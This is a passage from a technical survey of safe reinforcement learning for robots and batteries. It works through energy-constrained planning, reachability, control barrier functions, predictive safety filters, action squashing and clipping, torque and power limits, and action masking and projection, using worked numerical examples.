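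An action is safe if the robot's charge covers the expression in brackets, which is the energy the action uses plus the most the robot might need afterwards. In the 2021 paper's example, the battery holds 20 units. From a junction, the robot can drive to a charger, which uses 2 units, or try for its goal, which uses 5 and succeeds half the time. If it fails, returning to the junction uses another 3. Trying for the goal is therefore safe only with at least 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 units. Driving from the charger to the junction uses 1 unit, so a fully charged robot arrives with 19. After one failure it returns with 11 and can try again. After a second it has 3 and must recharge. It can repeat this cycle as often as necessary without running out, so it reaches the goal with probability one.

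The running time is polynomial in the size of the model and in the number of digits of the capacity. Switching from watt-hours to hundredths of a watt-hour adds little to it, since the map still needs only 10,000 values of v. The proof assumes that the robot cannot go round in a circle without using energy and that recharging is instant and complete. Models that allow gradual charging, such as from solar panels, are at least as hard to solve as mean-payoff games, for which Blahoudek and colleagues knew of no polynomial-time algorithm.

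Engineers can also use the method to choose the smallest battery that will work, which matters because batteries make up as much as half the weight of some small drones. In *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Multi-Agent Minimal-Capacity Planning*, Cubuktepe, Blahoudek and Topcu (2021) find the smallest sufficient capacity by binary search, solving the model once for each capacity they try. They applied the method to underwater vehicles in random ocean currents and planned for hundreds of vehicles and monitoring sites. In the junction example, a robot that starts at the charger needs a capacity of 11 units, 1 to reach the junction and 10 to try for the goal.

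### When no battery is large enough

The worst-case rule has a drastic consequence for actions that can fail again and again. Suppose the robot must climb a kerb to reach its charger. Each attempt costs 4 units and fails with probability 0.1, leaving the robot where it was. The least charge then has to satisfy

$$v = 4 + \max(0,\, v)$$

No finite number works, so v stays at infinity. By the strict definition, no battery is large enough to keep the robot within its limits, even though the robot needs only 4 / 0.9, or about 4.4 units, on average.

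What the robot can do is reserve enough charge for several attempts. The probability that n attempts in a row all fail is 0.1 to the power of n:

| Reserve | Attempts | Risk per trip | Risk over 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 1 | 0.1 | over 99.99% |
| 8 units | 2 | 0.01 | over 99.99% |
| 12 units | 3 | 0.001 | 63% |
| 16 units | 4 | 0.0001 | 10% |
| 20 units | 5 | 0.00001 | 1% |

A reserve of 12 units leaves a risk of 0.001. Each additional 4 units divides the risk by ten, but no reserve reduces it to zero.

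Whether a hard limit can be guaranteed therefore depends on the worst case in the model. The 12 units give a hard guarantee if engineers can establish that the kerb never takes more than three attempts, and otherwise satisfy only a chance constraint. Modelling wind with a normal distribution raises the same problem, because it gives even the most violent gust some probability. The robust methods surveyed in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) instead assume that disturbances have a fixed maximum, and their guarantees hold only as long as real disturbances don't exceed it.

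Accepting a small risk can also save a lot of energy, because many attempts rarely fail on the same route. If the route has ten moves like the one at the kerb, reserving three attempts for each takes 120 units. A shared reserve of 64 units covers 16 attempts, and the risk that it runs out before all ten moves succeed is about 0.0005.

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows an action only if the agent can afterwards meet its safety requirement with at least a set probability. However, the rule covers only risk from the current state onward, not risks the agent has already taken. An agent that has survived one small risk may take another of the same size, and the total risk can grow as it does in the last column of the table.

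### When the robot is unsure where it is

*Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs* (Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný, 2023) extends the battery calculation to robots that can't be sure where they are, for example because a camera image could come from either of two corridors. The robot keeps a list of every place it could be and updates the list after each action and observation. It may take an action only if it has enough charge for every possible outcome from every place on the list.

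A robot that knows only a list of places where it might be can need more charge than it would need at any single place on the list. Suppose the charger is 10 units away, but the robot does not know whether the charger is to its left or right. If it knew, it would need only enough charge to drive 10 units. If it has to guess and cannot see the charger until it arrives, it needs enough for 30, because it may drive 10 units the wrong way and then 20 back.

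For each list and action, the method stores the lowest charge at which the action is allowed. These thresholds rule out every action that could drain the battery or leave the robot unable to reach its goal safely, and they allow all others. The table of thresholds grows quickly because n places can form 2ⁿ different lists, which is about a thousand for ten places and about a billion for thirty.

The method assumes that the robot's charge is known, but it can handle an imprecise sensor by subtracting the largest possible error from the reading. If the delivery robot's gauge can be wrong by two percentage points, a reading of 31% is treated as 29%.

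### How actuator limits shrink the safe set

A weak actuator makes the safe set smaller. Suppose the robot is driving towards a wall at speed v, and the most it can brake is β metres per second squared. It can stop in time only if its distance d from the wall satisfies

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2\beta}$$

At 2 m/s, a robot with β = 2 needs 1 m to stop. If a wet floor reduces β to 1, it needs 2 m. A robot moving at that speed 1.5 m from the wall can therefore stop in time on the dry floor but not on the wet one.

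The condition also determines which actions are safe. Suppose the robot receives a new command every 0.1 seconds and is driving at 2 m/s on the dry floor. At 1.2 m from the wall, it may coast for one more step but must not speed up, since coasting leaves it exactly the 1 m it needs to stop. At 1.1 m it has to brake at about 1 m/s² or harder, and at 1 m it has to brake as hard as it can. The Franka arm's speed limits are lower near its end stops for the same reason.

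A robot can also be below its speed limit but unable to avoid exceeding it later. On a 15° slope, gravity accelerates the robot by 2.54 m/s², so even with a full 2 m/s² of braking it gains 0.54 m/s every second. If the speed limit is 2 m/s and the ramp is 3 m long, the robot must start down it at no more than 0.87 m/s. Starting at 1.5 m/s breaks no limit at the top but makes a violation further down unavoidable. On a ramp longer than about 3.7 m, even a robot that starts from rest will exceed the limit before reaching the bottom.

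The safe set in these examples has a simple formula, but for most machines no such formula exists. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the largest safe set is difficult to compute for nonlinear systems with actuator limits. Engineers mainly use three methods to compute or approximate it.

### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis gives each state a number for the worst violation that the best policy cannot avoid. Let h(s) be positive when the state s breaks a limit and negative or zero otherwise. For a battery with a 20% floor, h could be 20 minus the state of charge. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) gives the definition as

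$$V^*(s) = \min_\pi \max_t h(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s$$

The largest safe set contains exactly the states with V*(s) ≤ 0. If f(s,a) is the state that follows s after action a, the function satisfies

$$V^*(s) = \max\Bigl(h(s),\; \min_a V^*\bigl(f(s,a)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

A computer can start with V = h and apply this equation until the values settle. An action is safe if it leads to a state whose value is zero or less.

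For the robot and the wall, V* is v²/(2β) − d, the robot's stopping distance under full braking minus its distance from the wall. At 2 m/s and 1.5 m from the wall, V* is −0.5 m on the dry floor and +0.5 m on the wet one. V* has no discount factor, so the long delays that make a penalty ineffective do not affect it.

The method needs the limits and a model of the dynamics, and it can allow for disturbances by assuming the worst one at every step. According to Schoellig and colleagues, it usually gives a close approximation to the largest safe set. Its weakness is that the calculation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points for each variable, a robot described by position and speed needs 10,000 points, and one with six variables needs a trillion. For a walking robot with 12 joints, the joint positions and speeds alone make up 24 variables, which would take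 10⁴⁸ points.

Linear machines allow a shortcut, because a computer can handle whole sets of states at once. Suppose the next state is Ax + Bu + w, where the command u lies in a set U and the disturbance w in a set W. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026), a case study on drones, calculates the states from which the machine can reach a target set 𝒯 in one step as

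$$\mathrm{Pre}(\mathcal{T}) = A^{-1}\bigl((\mathcal{T} \ominus W) \oplus (-BU)\bigr)$$

The operation ⊖ shrinks the target so that no disturbance can push the machine from the smaller set out of the original target. The operation ⊕ then enlarges the result by everything the actuators can do. If the actuators are half as strong, it enlarges the set by half as much. Each round of the procedure for removing doomed states calculates Pre(Ω_k) and keeps the states that are also in Ω_k. The drone study represents the sets as zonotopes, symmetrical shapes with flat sides that a computer can store compactly.

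### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function describes a safe set with a formula b(x), which is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. The controller then needs to look only one step ahead. In its simplest form, the condition is

$$b\bigl(f(x,u)\bigr) \ge (1-\alpha)\, b(x), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1$$

With α = 0.2, for example, the distance to the edge of the set, as measured by b, may shrink by at most a fifth in each step. If b starts out positive, it can never become negative. The heating limit in the robot Olaf's training is the continuous-time version of this condition, with b = T_max − T. A safety filter can enforce such a condition by choosing the permitted command closest to the agent's:

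$$u^* = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_{\mathrm{agent}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to the barrier condition}$$

This problem is small enough to solve at every step, and for many machines it is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly.

A valid b is hard to find. For the robot and the wall, the obvious choice, the distance itself (b = d), is not valid. With α = 0.2, a robot 1.2 m from the wall may move at most 0.24 m closer in the next step. At 2 m/s it covers only about 0.2 m, so the filter allows it to accelerate at 1 m/s². One step later it is 0.995 m from the wall and moving at 2.1 m/s. It may now move at most 0.199 m closer, which would require braking at 2.2 m/s². The brake can deliver only 2 m/s², so no available command satisfies the filter, and the robot can no longer stop before the wall.

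The mistake was designing b without accounting for the brake's limit. *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (2026) gives an exact test for machines with one command. A permitted command exists only if the largest lower bound on it does not exceed the smallest upper bound. In the example, the brake cannot produce an acceleration below −2 m/s², but the barrier condition requires −2.2 m/s² or lower, so no acceleration satisfies both.

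A better choice is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop:

$$b(d,v) = d - \frac{v^2}{2\beta}$$

Full braking leaves this quantity unchanged and so always satisfies the barrier condition, which means the filter always has at least one command to choose from. A suitable barrier function is hard to find for more complicated machines. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) calls this an open problem for nonlinear systems with limited actuators. It also warns that small fluctuations near the edge of the set can switch the constraint on and off, producing jerky commands that wear out the actuators.

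One solution starts with a fallback controller that engineers already know to be safe, such as full braking. The method in *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) predicts the path the machine would follow if the fallback controller took over now. It permits only commands that keep this path within the limits and ending in a region known to be safe. The method guarantees that such a command always exists within the actuators' range, and it enlarges the safe region while the machine runs.

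Disturbances and the time between commands require an extra margin. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Reorientation with Pointing Keep-Out Constraint* (2026) trains a spacecraft to turn without pointing in a forbidden direction. Its barrier function accounts for the limited torque, and the filter keeps the spacecraft in a smaller inner set of states to leave room for unknown disturbances and for changes between commands.

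### Predictive safety filters

Model predictive control plans a sequence of commands, carries out the first and then plans again. A predictive safety filter uses this to check the agent's action. It looks for a plan that begins as close as possible to what the agent wants to do and ends somewhere safe:

$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \quad & \lVert u_0 - u_{\mathrm{agent}} \rVert^2 \\
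\text{subject to} \quad & x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i), \quad g(x_i,u_i) \le 0, \quad x_N \in S_f
\end{aligned}$$

Here x₀ is the current state, g ≤ 0 expresses all the limits on states and commands, and N is the number of steps in the plan. The terminal set S_f is a small safe set in which a simple controller can keep the machine indefinitely. For a robot near a wall, S_f could contain every state in which the robot stands still.

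If the agent's action can begin such a plan, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise the filter changes it as little as possible. After each step, the rest of the previous plan is still valid, and the filter can extend it by one step because the machine can remain in S_f. Therefore, if the filter finds a plan at the start and the model is correct, a plan will exist at every later step.

The length of the plan determines which states the filter accepts. A robot that brakes at 2 m/s² can stop from 2 m/s within a plan of ten 0.1-second steps. With five steps, it can stop within the plan from at most 1 m/s, so the filter would reject any higher speed, even in an empty hall. For a charger half an hour away, the plan would need 18,000 steps. A consumption Markov decision process is better suited to that problem because a single action can cover a whole street.

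*A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) argues that predictive safety filters scale better than reachability analysis because they do not calculate the whole safe set. But the machine must solve an optimisation problem at every step, which is much harder if its dynamics are nonlinear. A related method, model predictive shielding, avoids the optimisation by simulating one fixed fallback controller. If the simulation shows that the fallback controller could not keep the machine safe after the agent's proposed action, the fallback controller acts instead of the agent.

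Schoellig and colleagues compare the three methods, all of which need a model of the dynamics:

| Method | Work in advance | Work at each step | States accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability analysis | Grows exponentially with the number of state variables | Look up a stored value | Approximately the largest safe set |
| Control barrier function | Find a valid function, often difficult for nonlinear machines | Solve a small one-step problem | Usually only part of the largest safe set |
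| Predictive safety filter | Find a small terminal set | Plan N steps ahead | States from which a plan reaches the terminal set in N steps |

### Planning in advance

Many machines need new commands too quickly for a predictive filter to solve a planning problem each time. Schäfer and colleagues therefore do the planning before training. They use model predictive control offline to find the feasible state-action space, which is the set of state and command combinations that can still satisfy every limit in future. During training and afterwards, a filter replaces any command outside this space with the nearest one inside it, which is called projection.

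In tests, the agent explored successfully on a physical, nonlinear laboratory machine with one degree of freedom, meaning that it can move in only one way. The agent's policy converged during training. The result is encouraging because the protection applies from the first training step, but a test on such a simple machine gives little evidence of how the method would work on a robot with many joints.

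Planning in advance also makes the number of combinations a problem again. If engineers tabulated 100 values each for the position, speed and command of a single joint, they would have a million combinations to check. A second joint would raise the number to a trillion.

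## Limits on the command itself: clipping, squashing and rate limits

A controller can usually enforce a limit on torque, voltage or charging power without the prediction that a limit on the state requires. It needs only the command and perhaps a measurement such as joint speed, so it can enforce the limit exactly at every step, including the first step of training. However, each method of enforcement changes how the agent explores and learns.

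### Clipping

Most policies for motors use a Gaussian (normal) distribution. In each state, the neural network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the agent draws its command u at random from that distribution. A Gaussian has no upper or lower limit, so some draws exceed what the motor accepts. Clipping replaces them with the nearest bound, where l is the lower bound and h the upper one:

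$$a = \max(l, \min(u, h))$$

Suppose torque must stay between −1 and 1, and the policy samples it from a Gaussian with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.5. About 34% of samples are above 1, and clipping reduces each of them to 1, so the average torque the motor receives is 0.685 instead of 0.8.

A policy gradient update multiplies the return that followed a command by the gradient of that command's log-probability. For the mean of a Gaussian, this gradient is (u − μ)/σ², where u has to be the original draw, not the clipped command a. If every command earned the same positive return, the mean should stay where it is on average, as it does with the original draws. With the clipped commands, the average gradient would be (0.685 − 0.8)/0.25 = −0.46, so the mean would fall.

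*Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (2025), a paper on a skateboarding robot, argues that the gradient is biased whenever the value is computed from the clipped command and the probability comes from a Gaussian. *Clipped Action Policy Gradient* (Fujita and Maeda, 2018), however, proves that there is no bias if the update uses the probability of the command sampled before clipping. Any sample beyond the bound has the same effect as the bound, so the clipping can be treated as part of the environment.

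The usual estimate is noisy, though. Draws of 1.05 and 2 both produce a torque of 1 and the same expected return, but their gradients are 1 and 4.8. Fujita and Maeda remove this noise by replacing the log-probability in the update with

$$\begin{cases} \log P(u \le l) & \text{if } u \le l \\ \log p(u) & \text{if } l < u < h \\ \log P(u \ge h) & \text{if } u \ge h \end{cases}$$

where p is the Gaussian's density and P the total probability beyond a bound. In the example, every draw above 1 now has a gradient of 2.14, which is the average over all such draws. The expected update stays the same and its variance falls, by about 10% here if all commands earn the same return. The proof requires independent draws for each motor, but it allows bounds that change with the state. In tests on simulated robots, the new estimator generally did better than the usual one. *Marginal Policy Gradients* (2018)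 extends the result and proves a larger reduction in variance.

Neither estimator helps much if the mean has drifted far past the bound. With a mean of 3, only about one draw in 32,000 is below the bound of 1. The motor almost always receives the same command, so the agent cannot learn whether a lower torque would be better.

### Squashing and bounded distributions

A squashed Gaussian policy draws a sample u from a Gaussian and passes it through the hyperbolic tangent, a = tanh(u), so a always lies between −1 and 1. The controller then multiplies a by the maximum torque. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) introduced a widely used actor-critic method that squashes actions this way and also rewards randomness in the policy.

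The function compresses large values. Near a = 0.9, it maps an interval of width 0.1 to one of width 0.019, so the same probability occupies about a fifth of the space and the density is about five times as high. The log-probability therefore needs a correction for each of the D motors:

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = \log p(u \mid s) - \sum_{i=1}^{D} \log\bigl(1 - \tanh^2(u_i)\bigr)$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style introduction, calls omitting this correction a common bug. Squashing also moves the peak of the distribution. If the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.5 before squashing, the most likely command is 0.84, although tanh(0.8) is 0.66. According to *Rethinking Soft Actor-Critic in High-Dimensional Action Spaces* (2024), ignoring this distortion substantially reduces performance on simulated humanoid tasks.

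Squashing also weakens the learning signal near the limits. In soft actor-critic, the critic's gradient reaches the policy through the hyperbolic tangent, whose derivative multiplies it by 1 − a², where a is the squashed action. This factor is 0.19 at a = 0.9 and 0.02 at a = 0.99. A robot that needs to brake as hard as possible might therefore learn to do so slowly.

*Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* (Shamass, 2026) tested this on a simulated cart that had to stop at a target as quickly as possible. The best policy applies full thrust in one direction and then in the other. Ordinary soft actor-critic took 31.6 steps on average, close to the optimum of 30.3. When Shamass added a term that restored the full gradient, the thrust was at least 0.9 in 99% of steps, but the cart reached its target in only 2% of runs. The added term kept pushing towards whichever limit the critic currently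 favoured, which made it harder to learn when to switch direction. A version of the same change also did not reliably improve driving in a more complex simulator.

A beta distribution needs neither clipping nor a correction, because it only covers the interval from 0 to 1. Its density is proportional to

$$x^{p-1}(1-x)^{q-1}$$

In a beta policy, the network outputs the parameters p and q of a beta distribution, and the controller rescales a sample x from it to the permitted range. With p = q = 1, every command in that range is equally likely, which is a convenient starting point for exploration. *SOMA* (2026), which describes a four-legged robot that moves stacks of objects, uses a beta policy because clipping concentrates probability at the bounds and weakens the gradients there.

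Older experiments also favour the beta distribution. Petrazzini and Antonelo (2021), in *Proximal Policy Optimization with Continuous Bounded Action Space via the Beta Distribution*, found that it raised the success rate in a simulated car race by 63% compared with a Gaussian. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020), it doubled the reward on a simulated humanoid. But if p and q are both above 1, the density falls to zero at the bounds, so the policy rarely comes very close to full torque while exploring, whereas a clipped Gaussian often applies exactly full torque.

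### Torque limits that fall with speed

Because a motor's available torque falls with speed, the permitted range changes from step to step. Olsen and Alexis (2026), in *Towards Low-Gravity Planetary Exploration using Reinforcement Learning*, model the limit as

$$\tau_{\max}(\omega) = \begin{cases} \tau_0 & \text{if } |\omega| \le \omega_{\mathrm{cut}} \\ \tau_0\left(1 - \dfrac{|\omega| - \omega_{\mathrm{cut}}}{\omega_{\mathrm{free}} - \omega_{\mathrm{cut}}}\right) & \text{if } \omega_{\mathrm{cut}} < |\omega| < \omega_{\mathrm{free}} \\ 0 & \text{if } |\omega| \ge \omega_{\mathrm{free}} \end{cases}$$

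where ω is the joint speed, τ₀ the full torque, ω_cut the speed up to which full torque is available and ω_free the speed at which none is left. If τ₀ is 20 Nm, ω_cut is 10 rad/s and ω_free is 30 rad/s, the motor can produce 10 Nm at 20 rad/s. Their policy outputs target joint angles, which a simple controller converts to torques. The torque limit has to apply after this conversion, because a permitted angle can still require too much torque.

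Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling*, derive a tighter limit from the supply voltage V:

$$(N\omega L i)^2 + (R i + N\omega\psi)^2 \le \left(\frac{0.95\,V}{\sqrt{3}}\right)^2$$

Here i is the current that produces the torque, ω is the motor speed, N is the number of pole pairs, L is the inductance, R is the resistance and ψ is the strength of the magnets. The first term grows with both speed and torque, so simpler models that leave it out overestimate the torque available in a sprint. The researchers imposed the limit during training for a 36.5 kg four-legged robot. In a comparison of training methods, the robot reached 12.4 m/s with this limit, 11.7 m/s with a simpler motor model and 11.0 m/s with no torque-speed limit. The robot ran faster after training in a stricter simulation because its policy could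 not come to depend on torque that the motors cannot deliver. *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also calculates torque limits from current and voltage instead of fixing them in advance.

A squashed policy can follow a changing limit if the controller multiplies tanh(u) by the current τ_max(ω). Another option is to truncate the Gaussian by discarding the part outside the limits and scaling up the rest so that its total probability is 1. *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2025) shows that the update has to take this scaling into account. Suppose the Gaussian's mean is 0.8, its standard deviation is 0.5, the upper limit has dropped to 0.5, and a command of 0.4 worked well. The average of the truncated distribution is about 0.19, so the agent should raise the Gaussian's mean to make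 0.4 more likely. An update based on the original Gaussian would lower the mean, because 0.4 is less than 0.8.

Stolz and colleagues tested both kinds of update on two navigation tasks and a simulated drone. Agents that used the original Gaussian's probabilities mostly failed to learn. When each command has its own upper and lower limit, the correct probabilities have an exact formula and take almost no extra time to compute. More complicated limits require approximations.

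### Allowing only braking torque

Olsen and Alexis designed their 14.5 kg robot, Olympus, to jump on Mars. It turns its body in mid-air by swinging its legs, which meet so little resistance that they can become dangerously fast. The researchers therefore added a rule for training. Above a safe joint speed, the motor may only apply torque against the direction of motion:

$$\tau\,\omega \le 0 \quad \text{if } |\omega| > \omega_{\mathrm{safe}}$$

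The simulator can enforce this rule exactly, since the rule needs only the torque and the measured speed. But ω_safe still isn't a hard limit on speed, because a joint just below it can cross it before the next check, and an impact can push the joint even faster.

Olsen and Alexis applied the braking rule only for turning in mid-air and only in simulation, so their tests do not show how it would work on hardware. On the real robot, they enforced joint-angle limits, capped torque at 12 Nm and smoothed the leg movements with a moving average. With these precautions, a 90° roll took 2.6 seconds, compared with 0.96 seconds in simulation.

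Hard braking can also overheat a motor or trigger its overcurrent protection. In *OmniXtreme*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid to do flips and breakdance, and penalised high braking power for this reason. A robot that brakes near these limits needs a cap on braking torque as well.

### A power limit shared by all motors

A battery's power limit applies to all motors together:

$$\sum_i \tau_i\,\omega_i \le P_{\max}$$

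Suppose the delivery robot's battery can supply 200 W to two wheel motors, each turning at 20 rad/s and able to produce 8 Nm. At full torque, each motor uses 160 W, so together they use 320 W. Capping each at 5 Nm would keep the total within 200 W, but it would also rule out 8 Nm on one wheel and 2 Nm on the other, which uses the same power. The formula includes only mechanical power, but the battery must also supply the power lost as heat in the windings. With the constant that Ségas and colleagues measured for the Go2, two motors at 5 Nm produce another 25 W of heat, so the limit needs a term for it. P_max falls further near the charge floor.

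Action-constrained reinforcement learning deals with limits of this kind. In each state, the agent may use only a known set of allowed actions, and this applies throughout training. Kasaura, Miura and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints*, point out that ordinary squashing works only if each motor has its own fixed range. They generalise it by pulling each proposal towards a central allowed action c:

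$$a = c + \tanh\!\left(\frac{\lVert u - c \rVert}{\lVert b - c \rVert}\right)(b - c)$$

where b is the point at which the line from c through the proposal u reaches the limit. In the example, let c be zero torque. If the agent proposes 8 Nm for both wheels, b is 5 Nm for both, and the motors receive 5 × tanh(1.6), or about 4.6 Nm each. Some machines must never apply zero torque, so c has to be another point. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (2026) includes a procedure for finding one, for any set of allowed actions that is bounded and convex (without dents or holes).

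Simple approaches also work. Kasaura and colleagues compared 13 algorithms, some of which project forbidden actions onto the nearest allowed one. On the running robot HalfCheetah, with a cap on the total of joint speed times torque, soft actor-critic with projection and a penalty for proposing forbidden actions scored the highest reward, 9,973, compared with 7,904 for soft actor-critic with the generalised squashing.

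Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar (2025), in *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, train a normalizing flow to turn the agent's choices into allowed actions. A normalizing flow is an invertible neural network that reshapes one probability distribution into another. Before the agent starts learning, they penalise the flow for forbidden outputs and reward it for spreading its outputs widely, so that it covers most of the allowed set. The agent then chooses an input to the flow, and the flow's output becomes the command.

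On HalfCheetah with the same cap, 5.04% of the commands the flow proposed during training were forbidden, compared with 9.73% to 73.57% for four other methods. Rewards were similar to those of the best earlier methods. The finished policy still proposed forbidden commands in 5.32% of steps, so guaranteeing the limit requires a final projection of any command that is still forbidden. The flow did worse than an earlier flow-based method on a two-jointed arm with a fixed limit on combined torque, where 1.70% of its proposals were forbidden, compared with 0.03% for the earlier method.

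### Rate limits

At 100 commands per second, the Franka arm's rate limit of 1,000 Nm per second allows the torque to change by up to 10 Nm per command. A proposal of 70 Nm becomes 20 Nm if the last torque was 10 Nm, but 60 Nm if the last torque was 50 Nm. The agent therefore has to observe the last torque the motor received, which may differ from the one the agent proposed.

The agent can also output the change in torque instead of the torque. The change always has the same range, here −10 to 10 Nm, so ordinary squashing or a beta distribution can enforce the rate limit. The controller adds the change to the last torque and clips the sum to the motor's maximum. The agent still needs the last torque as an input, because the effect of a change depends on it.

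Power stations have similar limits, called ramp limits, on how quickly their output can rise or fall. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) includes them in a simulated task in which the agent schedules generators. The state contains each generator's current output. If a command would change that output too quickly, the simulator corrects the command and penalizes the agent.

Legged robots are often trained with only a reward penalty for sudden changes in action, which makes movements smoother but doesn't set a maximum rate of change. Tao and colleagues use such a penalty, as do Olsen and Alexis, who also include the previous action in the policy's observations.

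A rate limit can also conflict with another command limit. Suppose a joint is applying 40 Nm when its speed rises so quickly that the motor can produce only 25 Nm at the next step. If the rate limit lets the torque fall by at most 10 Nm per step, no command satisfies both limits. To avoid this, the controller has to reduce the torque earlier, which requires predicting the joint's speed.

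## Blocking or correcting actions before they are carried out

As in the earlier charge calculation, the battery's floor limits the power the delivery robot can draw. At 22% charge, the battery holds 10 Wh above the floor, of which 9.5 Wh reaches the motors and electronics. That allows at most 9.5 / 0.25 = 38 W over the next 15 minutes, but the agent's proposed action would use 200 W.

A controller can keep an agent within a power limit in three ways. An action mask removes forbidden options before the agent chooses. If the limit is 38 W and the options are 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 W, only 0 W remains. Projection replaces the agent's request with the nearest allowed value, so a request for 200 W becomes 38 W. A fallback controller discards the request and issues its own command, such as driving to the charger.

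Masking, projection and replacement all require a way to check whether an action is allowed. Masking also requires a list of actions short enough to check in full, projection requires a way to find the nearest allowed action, and replacement requires a second controller already known to be safe.

### Action masks

A policy with a finite list of actions usually gives each action a score, called a logit, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The mask first sets the score of every forbidden action to minus infinity, which makes its probability exactly zero:

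$$\pi(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}(s)} e^{z_b}} & \text{if } a \in \mathcal{A}(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here z_a is the score of action a, and 𝒜(s) is the set of actions allowed in state s. If three allowed actions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. If the mask removes the first action, the probabilities of the other two rise to 73% and 27%.

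*Cost-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking and Projection* (Chen, Kuo and Ou, 2026) uses a mask for a simulated grid battery that stores 10 MWh and can charge or discharge at up to 2.5 MW. Every hour the agent picks one of 21 power levels, from full charging to full discharging in steps of 10%. The mask keeps the charge between 2% and 98% and lets the power change by at most 20% of its maximum from one hour to the next. If the battery has just discharged at 50%, the agent may choose only from the five discharge levels from 30% to 70%.

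With a list of fixed levels, the agent cannot use all of the permitted range. The lowest discharging level uses 0.25 MWh in an hour, or 2.5% of the capacity. At 4% charge, the battery has only 0.2 MWh above its floor, so the mask has to block all discharging.

A mask can also leave the agent with no allowed action. Suppose this battery has just discharged at 50% power and has 11% charge left, which is 0.9 MWh above the floor. The limit on changes requires it to discharge at 30% power or more in the next hour, which uses 0.75 MWh even without losses and leaves at most 0.15 MWh above the floor. In the following hour it must discharge at 10% power or more, which needs 0.25 MWh. Every action then breaks either the limit on changes or the charge floor. The mask allowed the earlier steps because it checks only one hour ahead.

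Masks become impractical for machines with many actuators. With 21 levels for each joint, a walking robot's 12 joints have about 7 quadrillion combinations.

### Choosing a point in the allowed range

If the command is a single continuous number, the controller can calculate the lowest and highest allowed values and let the agent choose a value in that range. *Battery Energy Storage Sizing in PV Ramp-Rate Smoothing* (Omidi, Mishra and Almassalkhi, 2026) applies this method to batteries at solar power plants. A passing cloud can cut a plant's output within a minute, but grid rules often limit the change to 10% of its capacity per minute, so the battery has to make up the difference.

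Every minute their controller calculates three ranges for the battery's power: one that satisfies the grid rule, one that the power electronics can deliver, and one that keeps the charge within bounds. The allowed range runs from the highest of the three lower ends to the lowest of the three upper ends. The agent outputs a number a between −1 and 1, and the controller sets the power to

$$P = P_{\mathrm{low}} + \frac{a+1}{2}\,(P_{\mathrm{high}} - P_{\mathrm{low}})$$

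Suppose a 200 kW plant is sending 150 kW to the grid when a cloud cuts its solar output to 90 kW. The grid must receive between 130 and 170 kW, so the battery has to supply between 40 and 80 kW. If the battery can deliver at most 64.5 kW, the allowed range is 40 to 64.5 kW. The agent's output selects a value within this range, with a = 0 selecting the midpoint, 52.25 kW, so the agent cannot break a limit even before training.

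Efficiency depends on power, so the controller's charge calculation is designed to use the worst discharging efficiency in its data, 50%. With the same assumption, the delivery robot's power allowance at 22% charge would drop from 38 W to 20 W.

Omidi and colleagues compared the agent with a conventional controller that uses the same allowed range and always picks the value closest to zero. Both controllers keep the same limits, so the difference comes from what the agent learned. The agent began charging or discharging before a large change was likely, which spread the charging or discharging over several minutes. At three real sites, it needed a battery with 9–10% less power and 48–63% less storage, and the estimated cost was 17–22% lower. The storage advantage disappeared at one site when the researchers relaxed the grid rule to 20% per minute, because the agent kept preparing for changes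 that no longer required a response.

The allowed range is empty if the battery is too small. For the 200 kW site, the researchers found that 64.5 kW was enough on the test days. But the largest one-minute fall in the site's recordings was 61.7% of capacity, or 123 kW. If the battery had been idle just before, it would have had to supply about 103 kW. That is more than a 64.5 kW battery can deliver, so no command could have satisfied the grid rule.

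### Projection and the 2018 safety layer

With several actuators, the allowed actions form a region instead of a range, and projection replaces the agent's proposed action with the closest point in that region. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) introduced an early and influential version, a safety layer that learns how actions affect each limited quantity and then corrects forbidden actions with a short formula.

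Let c_i(s) be the current value of a limited quantity, such as speed, and C_i its highest permitted value. The layer predicts the value after the next step as

$$c_i(s') \approx c_i(s) + g_i(s)^\top a$$

The vector g_i(s) says how much each part of the action changes the quantity. A small neural network calculates it from the state. The prediction can be a complicated function of the state, but it is always a straight line in the action, which keeps the correction simple. The layer then solves

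$$\min_{a}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a - a_{\mathrm{agent}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_i(s) + g_i(s)^\top a \le C_i \ \text{ for every } i$$

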